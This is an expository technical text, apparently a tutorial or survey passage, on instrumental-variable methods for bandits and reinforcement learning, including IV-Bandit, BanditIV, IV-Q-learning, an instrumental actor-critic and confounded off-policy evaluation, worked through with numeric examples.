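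Thresholds offer a more local comparison. If a platform pays higher bonuses in cities with at least 100,000 users, a city with 100,100 users gets more than one with 99,900, although the two are probably very similar. Li and colleagues use a similar earnings threshold to study share repurchases. However, few cases lie close to any threshold, and the estimate applies only to those cases. The comparison is also misleading if city managers recruit users to qualify for the bonus, or if the platform starts advertising at the same threshold.

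### When exploration already does the job

A random price shock is both exploration and an instrument, although Li and colleagues describe the two as fundamentally different. They argue that exploration means trying actions that look inferior, while an instrument changes the data in a way that is unrelated to the reward error. Whether exploration can serve as an instrument depends on how the learner chooses its exploratory actions and how it uses the results.

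A learner that chooses actions using only the recorded state and its own random draws, like the delivery robot that tossed a coin, needs no separate instrument to remove confounding. Reward errors that the action itself causes still remain. If there are few states, the learner can average the rewards for each state and action.

With many states, a learner has to use a model, and exploration may not be enough if the model is wrong. In one of Nambiar and colleagues' simulations, the true effect of price on demand was −0.90. A learner that added random shocks to its prices but regressed demand on the full price estimated −0.50. This was the edge of the range it was allowed to consider, so without that limit, the estimate might have been further off. A learner that used the shocks as an instrument estimated −0.91.

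Adding shocks to the price reduces the bias but does not remove it. Suppose that, after the model adjusts for the features as well as it can, the planned price has a variance of 1 and a covariance of 0.4 with the demand error. Regressing demand on the planned price then misestimates the price effect by 0.4. Adding independent shocks with a variance of 0.1 reduces this error to 0.4/1.1, or about 0.36. Regressing demand on the shocks removes the bias, but only if the system recorded each shock separately from the final price.

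Exploration is also less useful when it is correlated with other influences on the reward. Nambiar and colleagues note that many earlier pricing methods changed prices by a fixed rule instead of at random. Even random changes can give a biased estimate if a rival's unobserved price experiments move together with the seller's own. *Conjectural Variations in Competitive Dynamic Pricing* (2026) shows that the seller then attributes part of the rival's effect to its own price. Suppose the seller loses 2 sales when it raises its price by 1 and gains 1 sale when a rival does the same. If the rival's experimental price rises by 0.5 on average whenever the seller's rises by 1, the seller will estimate that its own increase reduces sales by only 1.5. Including the rivals' prices in the regression solves this problem, if the seller can observe them.

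## Learning online with an instrument

A seller that adds random shocks to its prices has to estimate the effect of price while it is still setting prices. For many learners, as for this seller, each new estimate changes the next action, which determines what data arrive next. The instrument has to stay valid under this feedback, and the learner has to earn a good reward while it learns.

### Bandits with endogenous features

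An instrument that is valid across all rounds can be invalid within the rounds where the learner chose a particular arm. Suppose a website gives each visitor an interest score of Z + U. Z is 1 if the visitor got a randomly sent email and 0 otherwise. U is 1 if the visitor is in a good mood and 0 otherwise. The website can't observe mood, but a good mood makes a click on any banner more likely. Half of all visitors got the email, and half of each group are in a good mood. The website shows its risky banner only to visitors who score at least 1. Among these visitors, everyone without the email is in a good mood, but only half of those with the email are. Although the email was sent at random, it is correlated with mood in this banner's data, so 2SLS on that data alone is biased.

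The researchers who identified self-fulfilling bias designed an algorithm called IV-Bandit to avoid this problem. It estimates all the arms together in a single regression. With two arms and a list v of observed facts, the regression is

R = D₁ vᵀα₁ + D₂ vᵀα₂ + ε

where D₁ is 1 if the learner chose the first arm and 0 otherwise, and D₂ does the same for the second. The regression doesn't select rounds by the arm chosen, so the instruments remain unrelated to ε. The price is that the regression needs more instruments. With M arms and p facts it has Mp explanatory variables, and all of them may be endogenous. The designers make additional instruments out of existing ones, for example by recording whether Z is above some threshold. That is safe if the reward error averages zero at every value of Z, which is a stronger condition than zero correlation.

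IV-Bandit starts by choosing arms at random for a short time and running 2SLS separately for each arm, which is safe because random choices don't select visitors by their score. It then holds those estimates fixed for a while and uses them to choose the arm that looks best. The resulting data are similar to what the best policy would produce, which makes the first stage of the joint regression reliable. After that, it updates the joint regression every round, using all data except the initial random rounds. The greedy version chooses the arm with the highest estimated reward, while the UCB version adds a bonus for uncertainty.

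Regret is the total reward a learner loses compared with following the best policy from the start. Over T rounds, the greedy version's regret grows at most in proportion to log T, the slowest growth any algorithm can guarantee in this setting. The UCB version's bound is proportional to (log T)². Going from a thousand rounds to a million therefore doubles the greedy bound and quadruples the UCB bound. Both results assume that near-ties between arms are rare and that the instruments still separate the explanatory variables when the learner follows the best policy.

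In the two-arm simulation where the separate regressions failed, IV-Bandit chose arms at random for only 50 rounds and used the fixed estimates for another 50. After 20,000 rounds, its estimates of a true effect of 4 had a standard deviation of 0.11 in the greedy version and 0.08 in the UCB version. The estimates from a learner that ran 2SLS on the 50 random rounds and never updated had a standard deviation of 1.18. About 96% of IV-Bandit's 95% confidence intervals contained the true value.

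In this simulation, the learner could have chosen the right arm without the instrument by using only the rounds in which it picked at random. A visitor's reward error is the same whichever arm the learner picks, so in those rounds ordinary least squares misestimates both arms' coefficients by the same amount in a large sample, and the mistakes cancel when the learner compares the arms. The instrument is still useful because it recovers the coefficients and lets the learner use its non-random rounds too. It matters more when one arm's reward is known in advance, as in the example of self-fulfilling bias, because then only the other arm's estimate is wrong and the mistake doesn't cancel.

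### Choosing an arm by its instruments

BanditIV, the algorithm of Zhang and colleagues, avoids the selection problem differently. Each arm has features x and instruments z, with

x = Γz + u  and  R = βᵀx + ε

where u is the part of the features that the instruments don't predict, and may be correlated with ε. The learner sees the instruments, chooses an arm, and only then sees that arm's features and reward. Its choice therefore can't depend on u.

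In each round, BanditIV regresses past features on past instruments to estimate Γ, then regresses past rewards on the fitted features to estimate β. It puts a confidence region around each estimate and chooses the arm with the highest value of βᵀΓz for any Γ and β in those regions. Suppose there is one feature and one instrument, and the estimates are Γ = 1, plausibly between 0.8 and 1.2, and β = 2, plausibly between 1.5 and 2.5. An arm with z = 2 has an estimated reward of 2 × 1 × 2 = 4 but an optimistic reward of 2 × 1.2 × 2.5 = 6. Optimism makes the learner try arms it knows little about, which shrinks the regions.

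Zhang and colleagues prove that regret over T rounds is at most of order k√T, up to logarithmic factors, where k is the number of instruments. Because √T grows more slowly than T, the average loss per round still falls to zero as T increases. The bound is weaker than IV-Bandit's, but it doesn't assume that near-ties are rare.

Regret is measured against the arm that looks best from the instruments alone. Someone who knew β and could see every arm's features before choosing would do at least as well as this benchmark, and usually better. If the instruments predict the features poorly, a learner can have low regret and still miss most of the available reward.

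A variant called ε-BanditIV also takes a random arm with a small probability ε (not the reward error ε). Random choices reduce reward, but they ensure enough variation for the estimate of β to converge. A probability of √(log t / t) in round t meets the conditions for both the regret bound and the convergence proof. This is about 8% in round 1,000 and 3% in round 10,000.

With enough exploration, the estimates are approximately normal in large samples, so the learner can compute confidence intervals. In 1,000 trials of 1,000 rounds, 94.4% of the 95% intervals contained the true value with two instruments and 94.6% with one. The standard 2SLS variance formula uses the variance of ε alone, but the printed formula uses the variance of βᵀu + ε, the error from regressing rewards directly on the instruments. If β is 1, and u and ε each have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.5, the printed formula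 makes the intervals 1.7 times as wide as they should be. A negative correlation can make them too narrow.

Zhang and colleagues compared BanditIV and ε-BanditIV with two standard bandit algorithms, OFUL and Thompson sampling, over 2,000 rounds of artificial data with 50 arms. OFUL uses the same kind of optimism without an instrument. Thompson sampling draws coefficients at random from its current posterior distribution and chooses the best arm for that draw. BanditIV and ε-BanditIV had lower regret and more accurate estimates than both, especially when endogeneity was strong. BanditIV collected more reward than ε-BanditIV, which estimated β more accurately.

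They also tested the algorithms on auction records for online advertisements. An advertiser wants to know how much revenue an ad brings in, but it shows the ad only if it outbids its competitors, and unobserved changes in demand can affect both the competitors' bids and the advertiser's sales. After 2,000 auctions, the standard algorithms' estimation errors were about 2.7 times as large as those of the instrumental algorithms when endogeneity was weak, and more than three times as large when it was stronger. Zhang and colleagues suggest that political advertising could serve as an instrument, since it displaces commercial ads without directly affecting their revenue. In the test, however, they used a computer-generated instrument. The test therefore shows that the algorithms can use a valid instrument with realistic bids, but it doesn't show that advertisers have such an instrument.

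### One step of IV-Q-learning

When actions affect later states, the learner needs a Q-function. Li and colleagues adapt Q-learning by running two updates at the same time. Here φ denotes the features φ(S,A) of the current state and action, Z the instruments, and Γ the learner's current first-stage coefficients, so ΓZ is the learner's prediction of φ.

The learner first calculates the temporal-difference error, which is the gap between its new estimate of the action's value and its old one:

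δ = R + γ max over a′ of φ(S′,a′)ᵀθ − φᵀθ

It then updates the weights and the first stage:

θ ← Π[ θ + α₁ δ ΓZ ]

Γ ← Π[ Γ + α₂ (φ − ΓZ) Zᵀ ]

where α₁ and α₂ are step sizes. Ordinary Q-learning would multiply δ by φ. IV-Q-learning multiplies it by ΓZ, the part of φ that the instruments predict, and leaves δ itself as it was. The projection Π returns the coefficients to the nearest point of a preset region whenever they leave it. This prevents a few bad early steps from sending them far off course, provided that the region contains the correct values. The learner can also average each update over a batch of steps.

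The bonus example shows the difference in numbers. Let the features be 1 and A, and the instruments 1 and the coin. Suppose the platform may pay any bonus from 1 to 4, its choice doesn't affect future evenings, and γ = 0.5. Each unit of bonus adds 2 to the intended reward, so the best policy is to pay 4 every evening, which is worth 8/(1 − 0.5) = 16. The correct Q-function is therefore 8 + 2A, with weights (8, 2).

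Start from those weights and a correct first stage, which predicts a bonus of 2 after tails and 3 after heads. On a busy evening with tails, the dispatchers pay 3 and the observed reward is 8, so

δ = 8 + 0.5 × 16 − (8 + 2 × 3) = 2

All of this is reward error. With a step size of 0.1, ordinary Q-learning adds 0.1 × 2 × (1, 3) to the weights, making them (8.2, 2.6). IV-Q-learning instead adds 0.1 × 2 × (1, 2), making them (8.2, 2.4). The first stage predicted a bonus of 2, but the dispatchers paid 3, so the first-stage intercept rises from 2 to 2.1.

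Both methods have moved away from the correct weights, as any method will after a single noisy evening. What matters is the average over all four kinds of evening:

| Evening | Coin | Bonus A | Fitted bonus | δ | δ × bonus | δ × fitted bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet | 0 | 1 | 2 | −2 | −2 | −4 |
| Quiet | 1 | 2 | 3 | −2 | −4 | −6 |
| Busy | 0 | 3 | 2 | +2 | +6 | +4 |
| Busy | 1 | 4 | 3 | +2 | +8 | +6 |
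| Average | | | | 0 | +2 | 0 |

Starting from the correct bonus weight, ordinary Q-learning raises the weight on average. If the weight settles, it settles at 3.6, the biased least-squares slope. IV-Q-learning leaves the correct weight unchanged on average, because the fitted bonus is the same on busy and quiet evenings. In general, the reward error contributes E[ε ΓZ] = Γ E[εZ] to the average update, which is zero when the instruments are unrelated to the error.

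The learner computes δ from the actual features because fitted features would add first-stage errors to it. With the actual features, δ is unrelated to Z at the correct weights, so the average update there is zero even if Γ is still inaccurate. The learner also needs actual features to value the next state, because it has to compare actions that nobody took and that no instrument predicts.

### Letting the policy improve

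IV-Q-learning learns from a fixed behaviour policy. Li and colleagues also give an actor-critic version, which changes its policy as it learns. Its critic uses the same first stage, but estimates the value of the current policy instead of the best one:

θ ← Π[ θ + α₃ ( R + γ φ(S′,A′)ᵀθ − φᵀθ ) ΓZ ]

Here A′ is the action that the current policy takes next, so there is no maximum. The actor then changes the parameters ω of its policy π by

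ω ← Π[ ω + α₄ φᵀθ ∇ log π(A|S) ]

where ∇ log π(A|S) is the direction in which ω must move to make the action A more likely. Actions to which the critic assigns a high value therefore become more common.

Suppose the actor draws each bonus from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.4. Each bonus's contribution to the gradient for the average is the critic's value times the bonus minus the average, divided by 0.4². If the critic assigns 10 to a bonus 0.4 above the average and 9 to a bonus 0.4 below it, the contributions are +25 and −22.5. They sum to +2.5, so the average bonus rises.

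A poor starting policy does less harm here because the actor replaces it. As the policy improves, the data increasingly resemble what the best policy would produce. With a fixed behaviour policy, the learner can end up estimating the values of the best actions from data about quite different ones, and the maximum in Q-learning then carries the estimation errors into later updates.

The convergence proof for the actor-critic version requires the actor's average update to lead toward the best policy from anywhere in the permitted region, which rules out problems with several separate local optima. The proof doesn't restrict γ directly. The critic must also learn much faster than the actor to keep up with the changing policy. Li and colleagues set the critic's initial step size to ten times the actor's.

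### Confidence intervals from dependent data

Li and colleagues prove that both algorithms' estimates are approximately normal in large samples, under conditions that include convergence. If the step sizes shrink in proportion to 1/k, where k counts the updates, the error shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, so quadrupling the data halves the error, as in an ordinary regression. This result requires a large enough initial step size, and batches must grow more slowly than √T so that there are enough updates.

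The variance estimate has to account for correlation between steps. Suppose the terms that go into the updates have a correlation of 0.4 between neighbouring steps, 0.4² between steps two apart, and so on. Their average then has 1 + 2(0.4 + 0.4² + …) = 2.33 times the variance it would have if the steps were independent. Treating the steps as independent would therefore make confidence intervals about a third too narrow.

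The same theory gives an interval for the best action. With the features 1, S, A, SA, S² and A², the estimated best bonus is −(θ_A + θ_SA S)/(2θ_AA), where θ_A, θ_SA and θ_AA are the weights on A, SA and A². Its uncertainty comes from the uncertainty in these three weights. Li and colleagues' general formula leaves out how the features change with the action, which an implementation has to include.

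### What the simulation found

Li and colleagues tested both algorithms on a version of the delivery platform with the separable error discussed earlier. The intended reward is SA − A², and next month's users equal 0.5 + 0.4S + 0.2A plus noise. Only the A₂ part of the bonus causes the error, so the learner uses the other part, A₁, to form the instruments. A₁, SA₁ and A₁² are the instruments for A, SA and A², respectively.

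Each run had 10,000 steps. The best policy pays 0.048 + 0.527S at γ = 0.85 and 0.061 + 0.532S at γ = 0.95. The "easy" behaviour policy pays 0.6S on average and the "hard" one 0.8S. The actor-critic version starts from the same policies but can change them. The table gives results for the estimated best bonus at S = 1, where the correct answer is 0.575 for γ = 0.85 and 0.593 for γ = 0.95. Error means root-mean-square error, and coverage is the share of 95% intervals that contained the correct answer.

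| Setting | IV-Q-learning: bias | Error | Coverage | Actor-critic: bias | Error | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 0.85, easy | −0.001 | 0.017 | 99.2% | −0.003 | 0.026 | 96.8% |
| γ = 0.85, hard | 0.004 | 0.037 | 97.0% | 0.001 | 0.026 | 97.2% |
| γ = 0.95, easy | 0.015 | 0.050 | 93.8% | 0.006 | 0.068 | 96.6% |
| γ = 0.95, hard | 0.050 | 0.116 | 72.0% | 0.018 | 0.071 | 96.0% |

IV-Q-learning was more accurate with the easy policy, probably because it has fewer parameters to estimate. With the hard policy and γ = 0.95, it missed the correct bonus by about 0.12 and its intervals were unreliable. The actor-critic version's coverage stayed between 91% and 97% in every setting and at all three values of S that Li and colleagues report.

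Even the worst result loses little reward. Near the optimum, a bonus that is 0.116 too high or too low reduces discounted reward by only about 0.013, compared with an immediate reward of about 0.24 at S = 1. The unreliable intervals are a bigger problem for anyone who needs to know how much to trust the answer.

A third method estimated the reward by 2SLS, then used importance weighting to evaluate new policies from the recorded data, giving more weight to sequences of actions that the new policy would have been more likely to take. The weights multiply over time, so if an action is 1.5 times as likely under the new policy at each of ten steps, the sequence gets a weight of about 58. A few sequences can therefore dominate the result. At S = 1, this method's error was between 0.080 and 0.103, and its coverage was between 65% and 89%.

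The two main tables of results include no learner without an instrument, so they don't show how much bias the correction removed. Part of the answer can be calculated from the simulation's settings, though the paper doesn't include this calculation. Ordinary Q-learning, if it converged, would settle on the best policy for the intended reward plus the average error for each state and action. At S = 1, the bonus would then be too low by 0.006 at γ = 0.85 and 0.002 at γ = 0.95 with the easy policy, and by 0.051 and 0.046 with the hard one.

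The easy settings therefore had almost no bias to remove at that point. In the hardest setting, IV-Q-learning's error of 0.116 was more than twice the bias it was meant to correct. An ordinary learner would also have had some sampling error, so this isn't a full comparison, but it shows that using an instrument can add more error than it removes.

An ordinary actor-critic learner would not have needed correction in this simulation. The average reward error depends on the squared distance between the bonus and the policy's own average, so bonuses equally far above and below that average get the same error. The error therefore doesn't push the policy in either direction, and when the policy does move, the error stays centered on its new average. The results show that the instrumental actor-critic can find the right policy, but testing whether it needs the instrument would require a different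 error, such as one that grows with A₂ itself.

### When the updates converge

Poor results at γ = 0.95 are not surprising, since Q-learning with a weighted sum of features can diverge even without reward errors. The proof for IV-Q-learning requires a condition that rules this out. Let w be the difference between the current weights and the correct ones. For every possible w other than zero, the condition requires

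γ² E[ max over a′ of (φ(S′,a′)ᵀw)² ] < E[ ((ΓZ)ᵀw)² ]

by a margin proportional to the squared length of w, with Γ at its long-run value. The left side measures how strongly a mistake in the weights can feed back through the value of the next state. The right side measures how much of the mistake the instruments let the learner correct.

Li and colleagues note that γ can't be too close to 1 unless the instrument is strong and the behaviour policy is close to the best one. A minimum strength, which they don't state, follows in two steps. The maximum over next actions is at least as large as the value at A′, the action that the behaviour policy actually takes. And in the long run, the next state and action have the same distribution as the current ones. The left side is therefore at least γ² E[(φᵀw)²], so the condition can hold only if

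E[ ((ΓZ)ᵀw)² ] / E[ (φᵀw)² ] > γ²

The first stage must explain more than a share γ² of the uncentred variation (squared distance from zero, not from the average) in every weighted combination of the features. That share is about 72% at γ = 0.85, 90% at γ = 0.95 and 98% at γ = 0.99.

The first stage can fit each feature well separately and still fail the condition. In the simulation with the easy policy, it explains about 87% of the uncentred variation in the bonus, mostly because the bonus follows the number of users. But it explains only half of the variation in A − 0.6S, the part of the bonus that doesn't follow users, because A₁ and A₂ contribute equally to it. The condition therefore fails at both discount factors, yet IV-Q-learning did well at γ = 0.85. Together with the other assumptions, the condition is sufficient to prove convergence, but it is not necessary for convergence.

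In the bonus example, the coin explains a fifth of the variation in A − 2.5, so the condition can't hold for γ above √0.2, or about 0.45. Near the correct weights, though, the average update still shrinks small errors for any γ below 0.68. Above that, the errors grow, even though the coin is a valid instrument. Ordinary Q-learning with the same features is stable up to a γ of about 0.77, but it settles at the wrong weights.

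In this example, IV-Q-learning becomes stable for every γ below 1 if the feature A is replaced with A − 2.5, which measures the bonus from its average. The new feature describes the same Q-functions, but changing the bonus weight no longer also shifts the overall level of the values. Li and colleagues needed a related adjustment in their simulation. Without it, convergence required an initial step size of around 500 and about 400,000 steps, so they multiplied the updates by a matrix, estimated beforehand, that evened out the speed of learning in different directions. Their results at 10,000 steps depend on this matrix and on starting the first stage with an estimate from 500 random samples.

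### Choosing a method

None of these algorithms is suitable when the whole action causes the reward error. If a valid instrument exists, the choice of algorithm depends mainly on whether actions affect later states and whether the learner may change its behaviour.

| Situation | Method to try first | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Actions don't affect later states, and the learner sees the features before choosing | IV-Bandit | There are at least as many useful instruments as arms times features |
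| Actions don't affect later states, and the learner sees only the instruments before choosing | BanditIV, or ε-BanditIV if an accurate effect estimate matters more than reward | The instruments predict the features well |
| Actions affect later states, and the behaviour policy can't change | IV-Q-learning | Runs from different starting weights reach the same answer |
| Actions affect later states, and the policy can change during learning | Instrumental actor-critic | Runs from different starting policies reach the same answer |

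If there are few states and actions, a learner that can randomise its actions can remove confounding without any of these methods. It can record the random part of each action and use it as an instrument when there are many states or actions.

For a long horizon, the actor-critic version is safer when the policy can change. When it can't, centring the features and trying a lower γ can help, although a lower γ gives less weight to the future and may change which policy is best. If all the data are already available, the analyst can directly solve the equations that IV-Q-learning is meant to solve in small steps. Li and colleagues did this to check their share-repurchase results and found nearly the same policy. A direct solution avoids divergence, but a weak instrument will still make it imprecise.

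## Learning from logged data with hidden confounders

A hospital with ten years of treatment records can't go back and randomise the treatments. If its doctors based their decisions on things they didn't write down, an instrument can help only if it is already in the records. The hospital also can't safely try out a new policy, so it has to estimate the policy's value from data that a different policy produced, which is called off-policy evaluation.

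The delivery robot's log can serve as a small example. The operators delivered mostly in the rain, which lowered customers' ratings by as much as dry weather raised them. Delivering is really worth 0.8 and waiting 0, but the averages in the log are the other way round. Now suppose that the operators' screens displayed a reminder to deliver on a random half of all occasions, and that the log includes the reminders:

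| | No reminder | Reminder |
|---|---|---|
| Deliveries on rainy occasions | 80% | 100% |
| Deliveries on dry occasions | 0% | 20% |
| Deliveries on all occasions | 40% | 60% |
| Average observed reward | 0.32 | 0.48 |

It rained equally often in both groups, so the weather's effect on ratings averages to zero in each. If w_D and w_W are the intended rewards for delivering and waiting, then

0.4 w_D + 0.6 w_W = 0.32

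0.6 w_D + 0.4 w_W = 0.48

The solution is w_D = 0.8 and w_W = 0, which are the true values.

### When only the reward is confounded

Lu, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Statistical Estimation of Confounded Linear MDPs*, extend this calculation to many states and steps. They assume that the intended reward is a weighted sum of features, r(s,a) = φ(s,a)ᵀw, and that the probabilities of the next state are also linear in the features. The reward error may be related to the state and action, but it must average to zero at every value of the instrument:

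E[ε | Z = z] = 0

Let φ̄(z) be the average of the features over all logged steps with Z = z. In the robot example, φ̄ is (0.4, 0.6) without a reminder and (0.6, 0.4) with one. Averaging the observed reward at each value of z removes the error and leaves E[R | z] = φ̄(z)ᵀw. Multiplying both sides by φ̄(Z) and averaging over Z gives

w = M⁻¹ E[ φ̄(Z) R ], where M = E[ φ̄(Z) φ̄(Z)ᵀ ]

To value a policy π over many steps, the analyst also needs to know where each action leads. Let φ_π(s) be the average features when π chooses the action in state s. The same regression, with the next step's features in place of the reward, gives a matrix

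G = M⁻¹ E[ φ̄(Z) φ_π(S′)ᵀ ]

The weights θ of the policy's Q-function then solve θ = w + γGθ, the Bellman equation written in terms of weights. For the robot that always delivers, with γ = 0.9, the resulting Q-values are 8 for delivering and 7.2 for waiting once. Q-learning on the same log wrongly ranked waiting above delivering.

The estimator replaces each expectation with an average from the log. It first counts how often each state and action occurred with each value of the instrument, which gives φ̄. It then runs the two regressions and solves for θ.

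Lu and colleagues also require that, once the state and action are known, the instrument gives no further information about the error. This condition is stricter than their derivation needs, and it fails in the robot example because every delivery without a reminder was in the rain, but only five in six deliveries with a reminder were. One of their own examples, a separable action like the one in Li and colleagues' simulation, also violates the condition. Anyone who knows the total action and one part can work out the other part, and so learns something about the error.

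If every state-action pair has its own feature, and the instrument moves each feature independently, the strict condition can hold only if the observed reward is already unbiased. The condition that Li and colleagues state has the same drawback.

### How much the instrument has to move

The formula for w requires M to be invertible. Each value of the instrument supplies one vector φ̄(z), so the instrument needs at least as many values as there are features, and the vectors must span the feature space. A reminder with two values can separate two actions in one state. With more states, the analyst can use the state and the reminder together as the instrument, provided that the error is also unrelated to the state.

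Lu and colleagues measure this coverage by σ, the smallest eigenvalue of M. Leaving out logarithmic factors, they prove that the error in a policy's estimated value is at most of order

√( d / (σ² (1 − γ)⁴ n) )

where d is the number of features and n the number of logged steps. Raising γ from 0.9 to 0.95 therefore multiplies the data requirement in the bound by 16.

A weak instrument increases the data requirement just as much. In the robot example, the reminder raises the delivery rate by 20 percentage points and σ is 0.02. If the reminder raised the rate by only 10 points, σ would be 0.005 and the bound would require 16 times as much data. The bound probably overstates the increase, because the usual large-sample variance of an instrumental estimate implies only about four times as much data. Lu and colleagues also prove that the estimate is approximately normal in large samples, so an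 analyst can compute a confidence interval for it.

### When the hidden factor also changes the next state

Suppose that rain also floods the street, so the robot starts the next step in a state worth 2 less, whichever action it took. In the log, a flood followed 90% of deliveries and 10% of waits. A learner that treats this difference as an effect of the actions will estimate that delivering lowers future value by 0.9 × 0.8 × 2 = 1.44 relative to waiting, where 0.9 is the discount factor. Even with the correct rewards, it will estimate that delivering is worth 0.64 less than waiting.

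The reminder can correct this as well. Floods followed half of the steps in each group, so the same two equations now both have 0.5 on the right-hand side and give a 50% chance of flooding after either action. The matrix G already makes this correction if the hidden influence on the next state averages to zero at every value of the instrument. Lu and colleagues say their method extends readily to confounded transitions.

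If rain lasts from one step to the next, a flooded street is a sign that it is still raining, so the state itself is related to the reward error. The reminder changes only the action, so it can't remove that relationship. Most methods for confounded logs therefore assume that the hidden factor is memoryless, meaning that the recorded state captures everything about it that carries over to the next step.

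### Learning the transitions first

*Instrumental Variable Value Iteration for Causal Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Liao, Fu and colleagues, 2021) covers the case where the reward is known and only the next state is confounded. Its motivating example is newborns who may need intensive care. Mothers and doctors choose a hospital partly because of risks that the records omit, and those risks also affect the baby's health. Earlier studies of about 180,000 birth records from Pennsylvania used the extra travel time to a hospital with a high-level unit as an instrument. Travel time affects the choice of hospital, but it must have no other connection with the baby's health. This condition would fail if, for example, families living near such hospitals were healthier to begin with.

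In their model, the next state is

S′ = F(S,A) + e

where e is normally distributed noise that the decision-maker may have seen before choosing A. Regressing S′ on S and A gives F plus the average noise for that state and action. But the instrument is independent of e, so

E[ S′ | Z = z ] = E[ F(S,A) | Z = z ]

The algorithm estimates F by optimizing two sets of weights against each other. One set defines F, and the other defines the function of the instrument that best predicts F's remaining errors. F satisfies the equation when no function of the instrument can predict those errors. The algorithm then plans with the estimated F, working backwards from the last step to find the best action in each state.

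The instrument alone usually can't determine how F depends on the state. If each step's instrument is drawn independently of the state, E[S | z] is the same for every z, and the equation can't separate the state's effect from a constant. One solution, given in an appendix, is to include the current state among the instruments. This is valid because e is a fresh draw at every step.

Liao and colleagues point out that one instrument can serve a whole sequence of decisions, for example a doctor's lasting preference for a certain treatment. The sample size in their bound again grows as the instrument weakens, in this case with the inverse fourth power of its strength, which they measure in essentially the same way as σ. Halving the effect of a reminder would multiply that sample size by 256, although this is also only an upper bound.

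### Reweighting by the instrument

Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *An Instrumental Variable Approach to Confounded Off-Policy Evaluation*, allow the hidden factor to affect both the reward and the next state. Their action and instrument each have two values. Let p₁ and p₀ be the shares of deliveries with and without a reminder in a given state, and let π be the share under the policy to be evaluated. The method weights the two groups by

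c₁ = (π − p₀) / (p₁ − p₀) and c₀ = 1 − c₁

For a policy that always delivers, c₁ = (1 − 0.4)/0.2 = 3 and c₀ = −2. The estimated reward per step is 3 × 0.48 − 2 × 0.32 = 0.8, which is correct.

One weight is negative because the formula extrapolates. The operators delivered on 40% of occasions in one group and 60% in the other, and the formula extends a straight line through these two points to 100%. For policies that deliver between 40% and 60% of the time, both weights lie between 0 and 1.

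A straight-line fit is correct only if the hidden factor doesn't change an action's value. Suppose customers value a delivery at 1.2 in the rain and 0.4 in dry weather. The average value is still 0.8, but the observed rewards become 0.48 without a reminder and 0.64 with one. The estimate for always delivering rises to 0.96 per step, or 9.6 over an endless run instead of 8, and the estimate for never delivering rises from 0 to 0.16. The condition E[ε | z] = 0 fails here too, because operators delivered mostly in the rain. The extra value of rainy deliveries adds 0.16 to the average error in both groups, even though the reminders were random.

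This assumption looks doubtful in the application that motivated Xu and colleagues. A company bids to show an advertisement for its app, and the instrument is whether it bids. The hidden factor includes rivals' bids and the advertisement that appears if the company loses. Replacing an advertisement for a competing app may well bring more downloads than replacing one for shoes, in which case the hidden factor changes the value of the action.

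Reweighting also becomes unstable over many steps. Half of the robot's logged steps had a reminder, so the weights on individual steps are 3/0.5 = 6 and −2/0.5 = −4. These weights are multiplied across steps, so ten steps with reminders would have a weight of about 60 million. Xu and colleagues avoid such products with two estimators. One weights each step by how often the new policy would reach that state. The other fits a Q-function that depends on the instrument as well as the state and action, because a delivery without a reminder suggests rain and so predicts a different outcome.

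They then combine the two in a doubly robust estimator, which starts with the fitted Q-function's predicted value and adds a weighted average of that function's errors on the logged steps. Inaccurate weights do little harm if the Q-function is right, because its errors then average to zero, and if the weights are right, the added term cancels the Q-function's mistakes. Xu and colleagues prove that this estimator has the smallest variance possible in large samples under the assumptions of their model.

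### Choosing a policy from a fixed log

Finding the best policy is harder than evaluating one, because a search over many policies tends to pick one whose estimated value is too high. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Instrumental Variables in Confounded Markov Decision Processes* (Fu, Qi and colleagues, 2022) deals with this by choosing the policy with the best pessimistic estimate. If one policy's value is plausibly between 5 and 11 and another's between 6.5 and 7.5, the method chooses the second because its lower bound is higher, although its midpoint is lower.

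Pessimism reduces how much the log has to cover. When Fu and colleagues estimate values directly, the data need to cover only the states and actions that the best policy would visit, but the model must be able to represent the value of every policy considered. When they use weights, these requirements are roughly reversed. Their doubly robust version works if either set of requirements holds.

With N recorded sequences of T steps each, the gap between the chosen policy and the best one shrinks in proportion to log(NT)/√(NT). Going from 10,000 total steps to a million reduces that ratio by a factor of about 6.7. Because the ratio depends only on the product NT, more steps per patient can substitute for more patients. The tests used artificial records modelled on those of kidney-transplant patients.

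| Method | What is confounded | Is an instrument needed at every step? | Main restrictions | What it identifies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues | Reward; extends to the next state | Yes, for each logged step | Linear rewards and transitions; error averages to zero at each instrument value | Value of a given policy |
| Liao and colleagues (2021) | Next state | No, one can serve a whole sequence | Known reward; additive normal noise | Transition function, and from it the best policy |
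| Fu and colleagues | Reward and next state | Yes | Memoryless hidden factor; as many instrument values as actions | Best policy in a chosen class |
| Xu and colleagues | Reward and next state | Yes | Two actions and two instrument values; hidden factor doesn't change an action's effect | Value of a given policy |

Methods that allow both to be confounded estimate the observed reward a policy would earn if it chose the actions itself. If waiting robots ring doorbells to raise their scores, the estimate still includes the inflated scores.

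### An older use of instruments in reinforcement learning

Instruments also have a use in ordinary reinforcement learning, where the reward is sound and nothing is hidden. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *On Instrumental Variable Regression for Deep Offline Policy Evaluation*, trace it to 1996, when Steven Bradtke and Andrew Barto introduced least-squares temporal-difference learning. The Bellman equation for a fixed policy suggests a regression of the reward on the difference between current and next features:

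R = ( φ(S,A) − γφ(S′,A′) )ᵀθ + noise

The learner sees only one next state for each step, but the Bellman equation involves the average over all possible next states. The gap between the two is part of both the noise and the explanatory variable, so the regression is endogenous even though every reward is correct.

Suppose a robot picks up a parcel, earns no reward, and then meets an open road or a blocked one with equal probability. The open road gives a reward of 1, the blocked road gives 0, and the episode ends. With γ = 0.9, the true values are 0.45 for the pick-up, 1 for the open road and 0 for the blocked one. Least squares on the equation above gives 0.45, 0.78 and 0.22. It moves the two roads' values closer together because a smaller gap makes the next state's value look more predictable from the pick-up.

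Bradtke and Barto's solution was to use the current features as instruments. They help determine the next features, but they are unrelated to the luck in which next state occurred. The estimate is

θ = ( Φᵀ(Φ − γΦ′) )⁻¹ ΦᵀR

where the rows of Φ and Φ′ are the current and next features of each logged step. In the road example, this makes the prediction errors average to zero separately for each state, which gives the correct values.

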